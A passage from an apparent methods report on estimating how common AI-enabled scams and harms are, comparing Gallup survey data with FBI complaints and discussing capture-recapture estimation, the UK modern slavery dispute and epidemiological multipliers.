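Gallup calculated the interval for the mean with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the answers already collected. A bootstrap can't allow for a loss larger than any in the original sample, and it treats every answer as true. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the interval suggests. The FTC estimates that Americans actually lost close to $200 billion in 2024, well above the top of Gallup's range. The FTC may count more kinds of fraud, or Gallup's sample may have contained too few of the largest losses.

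If AI scams cost their victims the same on average as other scams, they cost Americans about $8 billion, or 12% of $68 billion. Gallup's sample has only about 57 reported AI scams, too few to test that assumption reliably, because one or two large losses could determine the result.

### Fear of AI crime in Australia

The Australian Institute of Criminology, a government body, surveyed a larger sample about AI crime, but it asked about people's fears and expectations. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) analyses answers from 6,292 adult internet users who completed an extra set of questions in the Australian Cybercrime Survey in July and August 2024. The institute filled quotas for age, sex and place of residence from panels that were only partly random samples, and the researchers are cautious about applying the results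 to all Australians.

About half of respondents (49.7%) were worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI, and 18.7% thought it likely within 12 months. The survey also listed 18 misuses of AI and asked whether each was common in Australia and whether it was likely to target the respondent or someone they knew. Location tracking came first on both questions. More than half thought it was common, and 45.5% expected it to affect them or someone they knew.

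Voce and colleagues think respondents probably overestimate their risk. They have no overall figure for AI crime to check this against, so they cite surveys of related crimes, most of which don't separate out AI. In a 2020 survey by Australia's online safety regulator, 16% of adults said someone had electronically tracked their location without consent. In the Australian Cybercrime Survey itself, 2.9% had experienced online stalking or harassment in the past year, and one in five said someone had compromised their financial accounts. That one in five is close to the 18.7% who expected to become victims of AI crime. If AI plays a part in many of these compromises, respondents may not be overestimating their risk.

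A question's wording can also make reasonable expectations look like excessive fear. 31.2% of respondents thought it likely that someone would use AI to make revenge pornography of them or someone they knew, while in another survey 3.7% of Australian adults said they had been victims of deepfake pornography or threats to post it. The first question also covers people the respondent knows, and if ten people each have an independent 3.7% chance of becoming victims, there is a 31% chance that at least one of them will.

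Worry is also a poor guide to who is most at risk. Respondents who used more than three AI apps worried less than others, but earlier research by the institute found that confident and frequent internet users are more likely to become victims of cybercrime. A rise in worry about AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI crime was increasing.

### Official crime surveys

Official crime surveys would be a natural place to ask victims about AI because they already use large samples and repeat their questions every year. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has covered fraud and computer misuse since 2017, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*. The survey added questions on phishing in 2023. *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales*, a July 2026 update from the Office for National Statistics, describes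 plans for an online version and redesigned questions about victimisation, but the plans don't mention AI.

Adding a question about AI would not immediately produce a reliable trend. ONS found that an apparent rise in anti-social behaviour was partly due to changes in how the survey has asked about it since April 2025. Another concern is the survey's response rate, which fell from 64% in the year to March 2020 to 48% in the year to March 2026. Florêncio and Herley show that when victims of a rare crime are twice as likely as others to respond, the estimated rate is about double the true one.

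An official survey of about 100,000 people, like the US crime survey of the 1990s, would cut the margin of sampling error on Gallup's 12% from 3.4 points to less than one. But victims would be no better at recognising AI, so even without sampling error, a reported 12% could still mean a true share of 5% or 28%.

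## Capture-recapture: inferring the unseen cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a way of estimating how many cases are missing from every list, based on how many appear on more than one. Biologists use it to count animals, and other researchers use it to count drug users, trafficking victims and people killed in wars.

### The two-list estimate

Suppose a biologist nets 200 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she nets 150 fish and finds tags on 30 of them, or 20%. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 20% of all the fish in the lake have tags. She tagged 200, so the lake holds about 1,000.

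The same reasoning works for lists of people. Let n1 be the number of people on one list, n2 the number on another, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n2, serves as an estimate of the first list's share of everyone, n1 / N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives:

N = n1 × n2 / m

This formula is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. A larger overlap suggests that the lists include a larger share of all cases.

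The idea predates its use on fish. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces it to John Graunt, who used similar reasoning to estimate London's population in 1661. In the 1820s the statistician Adolphe Quetelet wanted to use it for a more efficient census, but gave up after a critic questioned its assumptions, which statisticians still debate.

### What the formula assumes

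Both lists have to cover the same closed population. No fish may enter or leave the lake between the two catches, and two lists of crime victims must cover the same place and period. If one agency's list runs from January to December and another's from July to June, half the cases on each list cannot match any on the other, and the estimated yearly total doubles.

The matching also has to be correct. If half the tags fall off, the biologist finds 15 tagged fish instead of 30 and concludes that the lake holds 2,000 fish. A victim who gives a nickname to one agency and a full name to another has the same effect as a lost tag. Mistaking two people for one makes the estimate too low.

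The lists must be independent, meaning that appearing on one does not change the chance of appearing on the other. List dependence can lower or raise the estimate. The estimate falls if the police send victims to a charity, because the overlap grows, and rises if the charity deals with cases so that the police never hear of them, because the overlap shrinks.

Finally, at least one list has to give every case the same chance of appearing. Suppose half of 1,000 victims are willing to talk and have a 40% chance of being on each list, while the other half are reluctant and have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 250 people. About 85 will be on both, nearly all of them from the willing half, so the formula gives 735 instead of 1,000. But if one list were a random 20% of all victims, it would have 200 names, 50 of them would also be on the other list, and the formula would give 1,000.

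In the example that gave 735, the two organisations shared no names. The lists were dependent only because some people were more likely than others to appear on both. Binette and Steorts prove that with two lists, such differences always lower the estimate.

### Three or more lists

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the dependence instead of assuming there is none. Researchers usually call the method multiple systems estimation when it uses more than two lists. The invented figures below group cases by which of lists A, B and C they appear on.

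| | On list C | Not on list C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 20 | 50 |
| Only on A | 40 | 200 |
| Only on B | 30 | 150 |
| On neither A nor B | 120 | Unknown |

The odds ratio measures how strongly lists A and B depend on each other. It is the number of cases on both lists times the number on neither, divided by the product of the number on A but not B and the number on B but not A. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and a higher ratio means that cases on one list are more likely to be on the other. Among the cases on list C, the ratio is 20 × 120 / (40 × 30), or 2.

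The usual next step is to assume that the odds ratio is also 2 among the cases that are not on C. The unknown number must then be 1,200, because 50 × 1,200 / (200 × 150) is 2. Adding the 610 recorded cases gives a total of 1,810.

That assumption cannot be tested with the data. If the odds ratio outside list C were 1, there would be 600 unseen cases, and if it were 4, there would be 2,400. All three estimates fit the seven known counts perfectly, because they differ only in the number of unseen cases.

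Researchers usually express this as a log-linear model, which adds up terms to predict the logarithm of each count:

log(expected count) = base + list terms + pair terms + triple term

Each list term reflects how many cases that list catches, each pair term the dependence between two lists, and the triple term how that dependence changes with the third list. Only the base applies to cases on no list, so it is the logarithm of the number of unseen cases. With three lists, the model has eight terms but the analyst has only seven counts, so one term has to be fixed in advance. Analysts conventionally set the interaction among all the lists to zero. Adding lists doesn't remove the problem, since five lists produce 31 counts and 32 terms.

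The assumption also becomes harder to judge as the number of lists grows. Whitehead writes in *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption* that many statisticians, himself included, will be baffled by what it means for four lists. Experts on the subject can't say whether the assumption is reasonable unless a statistician can explain it to them.

Whitehead shows how much the choice can matter with data on people killed in the Kosovo war. Two of the four lists had 108 names in common, while 1,420 were on only one of the two and 577 on only the other. Assuming those two lists are independent gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with a 95% interval of 8,074 to 11,308. Using all four lists and setting the four-way interaction to zero gives 16,942, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,580. The second interval contains the first, so the results don't contradict each other, but an official's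 idea of the death toll would depend heavily on which estimate they saw.

### Chao's lower bound

In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao derived a minimum for populations in which some cases are harder to catch than others. It uses f1, the number of cases that appear on exactly one list, and f2, the number that appear on exactly two. With two lists and n different cases on them in total, the bound is:

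N ≥ n + f1² / (4 × f2)

For t lists, the added term is (t − 1) / t × f1² / (2 × f2). This gives a lower bound because hard-to-catch cases are overrepresented among the unseen, so there must be at least as many unseen cases as there would be if every case were equally easy to catch.

In the example with willing and reluctant victims, the bound is 735, the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two always match when there are two lists of equal length, and the bound is slightly higher when the lengths differ. The true total in the example is well above 735, so an analyst would be right to report "at least 735" but not "about 735". If being on one list keeps a case off the other, the overlap is too small and the bound may exceed the true total.

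### A test on scams with a known total

Gallup's survey of scam victims is a rare chance to check the formula, because it covered unreported scams as well as reported ones. Of every 100 scams that respondents described, they reported 10 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 7 to federal law enforcement and 13 to at least one of the two. Gallup doesn't give the number reported to both, but it must be 10 + 7 − 13 = 4.

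With only the two agencies' lists, the formula would give 10 × 7 / 4, or 17.5 scams, when the true number is 100. Chao's bound would be 13 + 9² / 16, or about 18, which is correct as a minimum but of little use for estimating the total.

The formula fails because people who report a scam to one agency are more likely to report it to another. Out of every 100 scams, 10 were reported to the FTC. Of those 10, 4 were also reported to federal law enforcement, compared with only 3 of the other 90, an odds ratio of about 19. If the two kinds of report had been independent, 0.7 scams per 100 would have been reported to both, instead of 4.

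Victims report large losses more often than small ones, but this explains only a small part of the overlap. Suppose a quarter of the scams caused small losses, half medium and a quarter large, and that reports to both agencies rose with the loss in the same proportion as federal reports overall. The expected overlap would then be about 0.9 per 100, still far below 4. Making a separate estimate for each size of loss would therefore remove only a small part of the error.

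Knowing where to report probably matters more. Gallup found that only 35% of adults thought they would know where to report a $5,000 scam. If the same is true of victims, and only those who know ever report to a federal agency, all the reports come from 35 of the 100 scams. Even if the two kinds of report were independent within that group, the overlap would be 2 and the formula would give an estimate of 35 scams. The estimate would leave out the other 65 because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

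The overlap is a small difference between Gallup's rounded percentages, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 5.5 per 100 scams, which would put the estimate between about 14 and 25. The sample is also small. An overlap of 4% is about 19 of the 472 scams, which gives the estimate of 17.5 a margin of roughly four either way, before allowing for Gallup's weighting. Some respondents may also have ticked both boxes after making one report. But the formula would give 100 only if about three scams in the sample had gone to both agencies, so neither rounding nor chance plausibly explains the whole error.

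The agencies' databases could overlap even more than victims' answers suggest. Gallup notes that the FTC's complaint network also takes in reports from other federal agencies, state police and consumer groups. If the network copied every report made to federal law enforcement, all 7 scams on the federal law enforcement list would also be on the FTC's list of 13. The formula would then give a total of 13, which would imply that no scam had gone unreported.

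### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The best-known recent argument about the method concerns victims of forced labour, trafficking and similar exploitation in the UK. In 2014 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, published Bernard Silverman's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims in the previous year, based on records of 2,744 potential victims. The estimate became part of the strategy leading to the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, called the findings tentative because some of the assumptions were hard to verify.

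*Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) presented the work to a wider audience. One version combined the records into five lists, from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, police forces, government bodies and the public. Only 221 of the 2,744 people (8%) were on more than one list. Because there were so few overlaps, the researchers modelled dependence between two lists only if it was statistically significant, and treated the other pairs as independent.

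In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) analysed the same five lists in other ways and got very different results.

| How the model treats dependence between lists | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Significant pairs only (Bales and colleagues) | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Start with all pairs and triples, then remove terms that add little | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
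| All pairs and triples | 3,392 | 2,751 to 64,373 |

The top two rows have nearly the same estimate, but the original interval is much narrower. To test whether that precision was real, Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets with 8,432 unseen victims each. With only the significant pairs, the 95% intervals contained the true number 39.1% of the time, and the average estimate was 12,193. With all ten pairs, the intervals contained the true number 94.4% of the time.

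The estimates that allow for triple interactions are a more serious problem. No test on the 2,744 records can show that the interactions involving all the lists are absent, and there are too few records to test the smaller interactions reliably. When Whitehead and colleagues generated data with triple interactions and 648 unseen victims, the original method's average estimate was 12,782, and none of its 10,000 intervals contained the true number. They also cite two analyses of Dutch data for 2014 that estimated 17,812 and 7,840 victims, with intervals that don't overlap. They conclude that researchers should stop using the method for modern slavery and might do better to track changes in the number of recorded victims.

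Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended it in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. One of their main arguments, according to the critics' reply in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), was that the objection to selecting terms would discredit statistical modelling in general. Another was that the artificial data should have come from a model in which the pairs that Bales and colleagues left out were independent. The critics answered that a sound method should work whether or not those pairs are independent. They added that two standard ways of comparing models give different answers on whether the model that estimates 5,552 victims is better than the original one.

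By then, Silverman had found weaknesses too. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) reported that a small share of the possible models give rather different answers and that some selection methods would choose one of them. He and two colleagues later developed a bootstrap that allows for the choice of model. It widened the interval to 9,300–14,300, and in one simulation such intervals contained the true number 90% of the time. The bootstrap fixes much of the false precision, but it still requires the untestable assumption.

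Binette and Steorts tested capture-recapture methods on populations of known size. They treated everyone on one list as a complete population, then estimated its size using only the people who also appeared on other lists. For example, British local authorities knew of 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists, so a good method should estimate about 94 from the data on those 40. They ran 11 such tests on British, Dutch and Australian data. The best-performing method's estimates were typically about 16% too low, and its 95% intervals contained the true number about 90% of the time.

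Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but warn that they may not apply to victims whom nobody has found. At least one organisation already knew about everyone in the tests. A similar test on Gallup's data would check whether the FTC and the FBI could estimate how many victims told their banks, but it would not cover victims who told no one.

They also calculated that if three-quarters of the population is unseen and people's chances of appearing on each list differ moderately, the estimate can be about half the true total, even with six lists. The UK estimate could instead be too high, because organisations that refer victims elsewhere or take over their cases may have made the overlap between lists too small.

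In March 2020 the UK's Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the 2014 exercise, citing changes to some data sources, reliance on administrative records and problems with the statistical model. Researchers disagreed in a Policing Insight article about a later review of the options. They ranked multiple systems estimation and carefully designed surveys among the best methods available, and said a new estimate was needed.

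### Which lists of AI harm could be used

A search found no studies that apply capture-recapture to AI incidents or AI-enabled crime. The closest study, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs. It doesn't measure harm, but it tests the method in a setting where the true number is known.

Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and interrupted the software that carried two activity logs, so that both lost records. A third source, the final state of the system, showed what the agents had changed. When the analysis used all three, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 valid runs. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs. Because the same interruption had removed records from both logs, they overlapped far more than independent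 logs would have, and the two-log estimate was too low. On average, it missed about 54 actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

Two databases of AI incidents would have much the same weakness, because both depend on what journalists cover. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218, and the two probably draw on many of the same sources.

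Suppose there are 10,000 incidents in a year and the press covers 500. Two databases each pick up 300 of the 500, and their choices are independent, so 180 incidents appear in both. The formula gives 300 × 300 / 180, or 500, which is the correct number of incidents in the news. The other 9,500 don't affect the result.

Matching entries would be difficult too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database have different data structures. An entry can also cover several related events. If one database has a single entry for a wave of deepfake scams and the other has six, an analyst has to decide whether to count one match, six or none.

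Lists of accounts banned by two AI companies would at least cover misuse that never reaches the news. Suppose 1,000 offenders use both companies' models, and each company independently catches 200 of them. About 40 will be on both lists, and the formula will give roughly the right total. But if the companies don't share identifying details and an analyst can match only 10 of the 40, the estimate rises to 4,000.

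Tips between companies have the opposite effect. Suppose one company tells the other about its 200 offenders, so the second company catches 120 of them instead of 40, along with 160 others. The estimate falls to 200 × 280 / 120, or 467. Offenders who move to a second company after a ban at the first can also inflate the overlap, because the ban gives the second company a chance to catch them. If they move before the first company detects them, the overlap may be too small. An analyst can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low without knowing which of these effects is strongest. Offenders who use only open-weight models on their own computers can't appear on either list.

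Complaints to banks and to the police are more promising. Both lists cover victims and usually include names and dates, and the banks' list would be long. Gallup found that 55 scams in 100 were reported to banks and 18 to state or local police. With those figures, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be at least 55, because it can't be lower than the longer list. If the dependence were as strong as between the two kinds of federal report, the estimate would be about 58, which is still far better than 17.5.

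But that would be an estimate of all scams, not just those involving AI. Banks and police mostly depend on victims to tell them that a scam involved AI. In the opening example, only 900 of the 3,000 victims recognised the AI, so an estimate from two lists of victims who mentioned it could be at most 900, even if the lists were independent.

The formula needs two lists of the same thing, so an analyst can't directly combine an AI company's list of banned accounts with a police list of victims. Dependence would be less of a worry with these lists, since one covers offenders and the other covers victims, but their entries don't correspond. The dating-app studio that Anthropic banned was one offender, and its invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. An analyst would first have to turn both lists into lists of operations, for example by matching a website or phone number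 in the scammer's requests to one in the victims' complaints. AI companies don't publish such details, and many victims never learn who was behind the scam.

### Sensitivity to dependence

An analyst who can't rule out dependence can calculate how the answer changes with different amounts of it. For two lists, the calculation uses the odds ratio:

unseen cases = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / on both

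With an odds ratio of 1, this gives the same total as the Lincoln-Petersen formula. In Gallup's data, 6 scams per 100 went only to the FTC, 3 only to federal law enforcement and 4 to both, so the unseen number per 100 is 4.5 multiplied by the odds ratio.

| Assumed odds ratio | Estimated scams (true number: 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 17.5 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 5 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 58 |
| 19.3 | 100 |

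An analyst who allowed for an odds ratio of up to 5, thinking that cautious, would report a range of 17.5 to 35.5 and still miss nearly two-thirds of the scams. Theodoro's test needed a much smaller allowance. In half of the runs where it could be calculated, the odds ratio that would have given the exact answer was between 0.83 and 1.29. An interval that allowed for ratios from 1 to 1.5 contained the true number in 271 of 277 runs. That range suited one experimental system and was chosen after the results were known, so it is no guide to how victims report crimes.

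Binette and Steorts give a general formula for the error that also works for more than two lists. For two lists, it becomes:

relative error = share unseen × (1 / odds ratio − 1)

Dependence between the lists biases the estimate most when the lists include few of the cases, and lists of AI harm probably include very few. With an odds ratio of 2, the estimate is 25% too low if half the cases are unseen and 47.5% too low if 95% are. In Gallup's data, where 87% of scams were on neither list, an odds ratio of 19.3 makes the estimate 82.5% too low.

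Cases that can't enter either list have the same effect as strong dependence between the lists. In the example of two databases that follow the same news, the odds ratio across all 10,000 incidents is about 120, so an analyst who allowed for ratios only up to 20 would estimate at most about 2,000 incidents.

The lists alone can't show whether the right ratio is 2, 20 or 120. We know the ratio is 19.3 for federal scam reports only because Gallup also asked victims who had told neither agency. A survey like that already gives the share of cases that reach each agency, so an analyst could estimate the total without the overlap, by dividing either agency's count by its share.

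## Scaling up from recorded cases, stage by stage

Dividing a count by the share of cases that reach it is routine in epidemiology, where researchers picture the stages as a surveillance pyramid. Everyone who falls ill forms the base. A smaller group sees a doctor, fewer still take a test, and the cases that health authorities hear about form the tip. If the chance of passing each stage is known, then:

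total = recorded cases / (chance of passing stage 1 × chance of passing stage 2 × ...)

The chance at each stage applies only to cases that passed the stage before. If half of sick people see a doctor and a tenth of those give a sample that tests positive, 5% enter the record. Each recorded case then stands for 20 actual cases, so the multiplier is 20.

### How the US estimates food poisoning

Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, worked through the pyramid for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An infection enters the records only if the sick person seeks care and gives a specimen, a laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it, and the result reaches the health authorities. The researchers call losses before the final step underdiagnosis and losses at the final step underreporting.

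The salmonella estimate starts with 41,930 laboratory-confirmed cases a year. Multiplying by 29.3 to account for underdiagnosis gives about 1.2 million infections. Removing the 11% that people caught abroad and the 6% that didn't come from food leaves about a million.

The multiplier depends on how sick people are. About 35% of people with bloody diarrhoea saw a doctor, and 36% of those gave a stool sample, so about one case in eight reached a laboratory. For milder diarrhoea, 18% saw a doctor and 19% of those gave a sample, or about one in 29.

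In an update with the same title, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that six germs caused 9.9 million foodborne illnesses in 2019, with a 90% interval of 5.9 to 15.4 million. The table shows four of the six. The estimates are lower than confirmed cases times the multiplier because they leave out infections caught abroad or from sources other than food.

| Germ | Confirmed cases | Multiplier | Estimated illnesses | 90% interval |
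|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeria | 779 | 1.7 | 1,250 | 1,080 to 1,460 |
| Salmonella | 55,982 | About 39 | 1.28 million | 0.87 to 1.76 million |
| Campylobacter | 72,218 | 52.8 | 1.87 million | 0.70 to 3.76 million |
| *Clostridium perfringens* | 811 | About 1,100 | 889,000 | 19,300 to 3.09 million |

Listeria has a small multiplier because it makes people so ill that nearly all of them see a doctor. Applying campylobacter's multiplier to listeria would give about 41,000 infections. The multiplier also varies with severity within a single disease. For campylobacter, it is 52.8 for illnesses but only 1.7 for hospital admissions.

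The last row shows how wide an interval can be when multipliers are borrowed from other germs. *Clostridium perfringens* cases are counted only in reported outbreaks, so the researchers used one multiplier from other germs to account for cases outside outbreaks and another from salmonella to account for underdiagnosis. The top of the resulting interval is 160 times the bottom.

Multipliers also go out of date. Between the two studies, confirmed infections with one group of toxin-producing *E. coli* rose tenfold, from 1,579 to 15,648, as laboratories adopted more sensitive tests. The multiplier fell from 106.8 to 42.7, and the estimate of foodborne illnesses rose only 2.4-fold. An analyst who had kept the old multiplier would have counted much of the effect of better testing as a real increase in illness.

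For germs that laboratories seldom tested for, Scallan and colleagues started from the whole population instead of from recorded cases. They took the number of stomach illnesses from a survey, attributed 11% of them to norovirus and 26% of those to food, and estimated 5.5 million foodborne norovirus illnesses. The update scaled up from doctor visits and also estimated 5.5 million. But it attributed only 19% of norovirus infections to food, so the implied totals for norovirus from all sources were about 21 million in the first study and 29 million in the update. Part of that difference may be real, since the studies cover different years, but a reader who compared only the foodborne estimates would miss it.

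To get the intervals, the researchers gave each multiplier a lowest, most likely and highest value, drew values at random from the resulting distributions, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. They did not correct for false positives, because they regarded a germ found in a sick person as the most likely cause of the illness. A victim's belief that a scammer used AI is much weaker evidence than a laboratory result, so a pyramid for AI harm also needs a correction for false positives.

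### Fitting several sources at once

When two sources have data on the same stage, an analyst can combine them in an evidence synthesis. The analyst lists the unknown quantities, such as the number of infections and the chance of going to hospital, and states how each source's count depends on them. A Bayesian synthesis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses all the counts together to narrow the ranges.

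*The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) used this method to estimate what share of people with flu symptoms died. Dividing recorded deaths by recorded cases would have overestimated this share, because severe cases may be more likely to be recorded (CDC, *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza*, 2017). No city had good data on both mild and severe cases. New York concentrated on hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths, while Milwaukee tried to find everyone who had sought medical care. The researchers combined the two datasets and allowed for the chance of detection at each level of severity.

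Estimating the number of people ill from Milwaukee's cases gave an estimated death rate of 0.048% among those with symptoms, or about one in 2,100. Estimates based on New Yorkers' own reports of flu-like illness were seven to nine times lower. Both versions used the same deaths, so the conflict had to lie in the number of people ill, and averaging the results would have hidden it. Many of the self-reported illnesses may have been other infections, or the assumed share of sick people who see a doctor may have been wrong.

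### Two routes to the number of AI scams

A similar comparison is possible for US scams in 2025. The survey-based estimate uses Gallup's figure of 15.1 million adults who lost money to a scam, and respondents' reports that 12% of scams included AI. The complaint-based estimate scales up the FBI's records using Gallup's finding that victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement.

The FBI doesn't give a total for fraud complaints with the AI tag, but it can be worked out. Sixteen of the crime types in the agency's tables add up to its total of 452,868 fraud complaints, and 9,983 of those complaints have the tag.

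| Route | Calculation | Estimated scams |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, all scams | Gallup's estimate | 15.1 million |
| Complaints, all crimes | 1,008,597 / 7% | 14.4 million |
| Complaints, fraud only | 452,868 / 7% | 6.5 million |
| Survey, AI scams | 15.1 million × 12% | 1.8 million |
| Complaints, all crimes with the AI tag | 22,364 / 7% | 320,000 |
| Complaints, fraud with the AI tag | 9,983 / 7% | 143,000 |

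Sampling error doesn't explain the gap between the survey route's estimate of 1.8 million and the complaint route's 320,000. Allowing for the size of Gallup's sample, the first ranges from roughly 1.3 to 2.4 million and the second from roughly 230,000 to 510,000.

The gap is a factor of 5.7, the product of two smaller factors. The first, for reporting, would be 1 if the complaints scaled up to the same number of scams as the survey found. For all crimes, it is 1.05 (15.1 million over 14.4 million). The second, for how often AI is named, is 5.4 (12% in the survey over 2.2% in the complaints). On this reading, nearly the whole gap arises because people who complain don't mention AI, or because the FBI doesn't tag it.

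The close match between 14.4 and 15.1 million is partly luck, because many of the million complaints concern crimes that Gallup excluded. With fraud complaints alone, the reporting factor is 2.3. The AI factor stays at 5.4, because the AI tag is as common in fraud complaints as in complaints generally. The whole gap therefore grows to a factor of 12.7. If all 8,868 tagged complaints without a listed crime type were fraud, the AI factor would drop to 2.9, but it would still be larger than the reporting factor.

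The reporting factor rises again if we count only FBI complaints that reported a loss, to match Gallup, which counted only scams that cost money. In 2024, 256,256 of the FBI's 859,532 complaints (30%) reported a loss. If the share was the same in 2025, about 300,000 complaints involved a loss. Dividing by 7% gives 4.3 million scams and a reporting factor of 3.5.

The two sources differ in several other ways.

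| | Gallup's survey | FBI complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | US adults | People and companies; about 9% of complaints aren't assigned to a state or Washington, D.C. |
| What is counted | Adults who were scammed; for the 12% and 7%, the costliest scam in each household | Complaints, sometimes several from one victim |
| Loss of money | Required | Not required |
| Type of crime | Deception only | Also extortion, harassment and data breaches |
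| Timing | The scam happened in 2025 | The complaint arrived in 2025 |
| AI | The respondent says the scam included AI or a deepfake | The complaint refers to AI for any reason |

The routes are not independent either, because the 7% reporting rate comes from Gallup. If the true rate were 3.5%, the complaint route would give 640,000 AI scams instead of 320,000.

Both routes also miss AI use that victims never noticed, so the gap between them can't be used to estimate how common it is. Adding a stage for whether victims recognize AI means replacing Gallup's 12% with a corrected share, which ranged from 5% to 28% under the error rates considered for that survey. The number of AI-involved scams would then be between about 760,000 and 4.2 million.

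### The Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) applies a multiplier to money instead of victims. A 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 14% of fraud victims told the police, so the multiplier is 1 divided by 14%, or about 7.1. In its July 2026 update, the federation multiplies the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI by this number to get $148.2 billion, and the $893 million in AI-related losses to get $6.3 billion.

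The federation's March report cites rates both higher and lower than the 14% it presents as a cautious choice. The higher ones come from the Pew Research Center and IPX1031, a company that handles property exchanges. The lower ones come from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and from surveys for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The table shows how each rate would change the AI figure.

| Survey | Reported to | Rate | Implied AI losses |
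|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031, 2024 | Any relevant authority, probably including banks | 43% | $2.1 billion |
| Pew, 2025 | Law enforcement | 26% | $3.4 billion |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | Police | 14% | $6.3 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Law enforcement | About 10% | $8.9 billion |
| FTC surveys, 2005 to 2017 | Government agencies | 2.6% | $34 billion |

IPX1031's rate is a poor match for FBI complaints, but Pew asked about reporting to law enforcement, as the Bureau's survey did, and asked more recently. The $6.3 billion is therefore not a floor. None of these surveys measured reporting to the FBI's complaint centre specifically, but the centre's former head estimated in 2018 that 10% to 12% of victims reported to it.

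Applying a share of victims to a sum of money is also a problem, because victims report large losses more often than small ones. The federation acknowledges this but keeps the 14% because it knows of no reliable national estimate of the share of losses, in money, that is reported.

Gallup's survey gives a rough idea of the difference. Victims reported 13% of all scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but 20% of those that took $2,000 or more. About a quarter of scams were that large, and given the mean loss of $5,578, they must account for more than 80% of the money. So victims reported about 18% to 20% of the money lost, and a multiplier based on the 13% would be 40% to 50% too high. The same adjustment to the federation's multiplier would cut the $6.3 billion estimate to between $4.1 and $4.5 billion.

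The federation uses a multiplier of 7.1 for every type of crime, every age group and every state. This raises $3 billion in business email fraud to $21.6 billion, although the 14% comes from a survey of individuals, and companies have different reasons for not reporting fraud. By contrast, the 2025 food poisoning update used underdiagnosis multipliers from 1.7 for listeria to 52.8 for campylobacter.

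A constant multiplier also leaves AI-related losses at 4.3% of all losses, so the calculation adds nothing to what the FBI's tag already showed about AI's share. Leaving out victims who complained without mentioning AI makes the estimate too low, while applying a share of victims to dollar losses probably makes it too high. The result is fairly close to the $8 billion obtained by taking 12% of Gallup's total losses, but because there are errors in both directions, the match is weak support for either figure.

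In a July 2026 press release, the federation put total losses at $148.2 billion and said AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The total already includes that $6.3 billion, because the FBI uses AI as a label on complaints it also counts under other categories, such as investment fraud.

### Estimating the trend instead of the total

Mengesha and colleagues use multipliers for a more modest purpose, which is to assess whether a harm is growing faster or more slowly than the opportunities for it. A constant error in a multiplier cancels out of this comparison.

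An analyst first has to write a question with four parts, which the researchers abbreviate as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The researchers adapted this format from a template that doctors use to frame questions about treatments. Writing such a question would have exposed most of the mismatches between Gallup and the FBI in advance, because complaints from companies that lost no money can't answer a question about adults who did.

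The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, as in the scam estimates above.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts.
- Tier 4 is no estimate at all, for cases where experts can't agree or the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

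The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves.

If exposure is rising, the harm is "escalating" when harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" when harm per exposure is falling. If exposure is falling, the harm is "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" when harm per exposure is also falling. Total harm can still be growing when a harm is labeled "mitigating".

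Each of the four estimates also gets an uncertainty factor, u. The method treats the true value as log-normal, with a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. A computer draws all four values many times and counts how often each label applies. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat, and the method leaves those draws unclassified.

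### Conversations about self-harm

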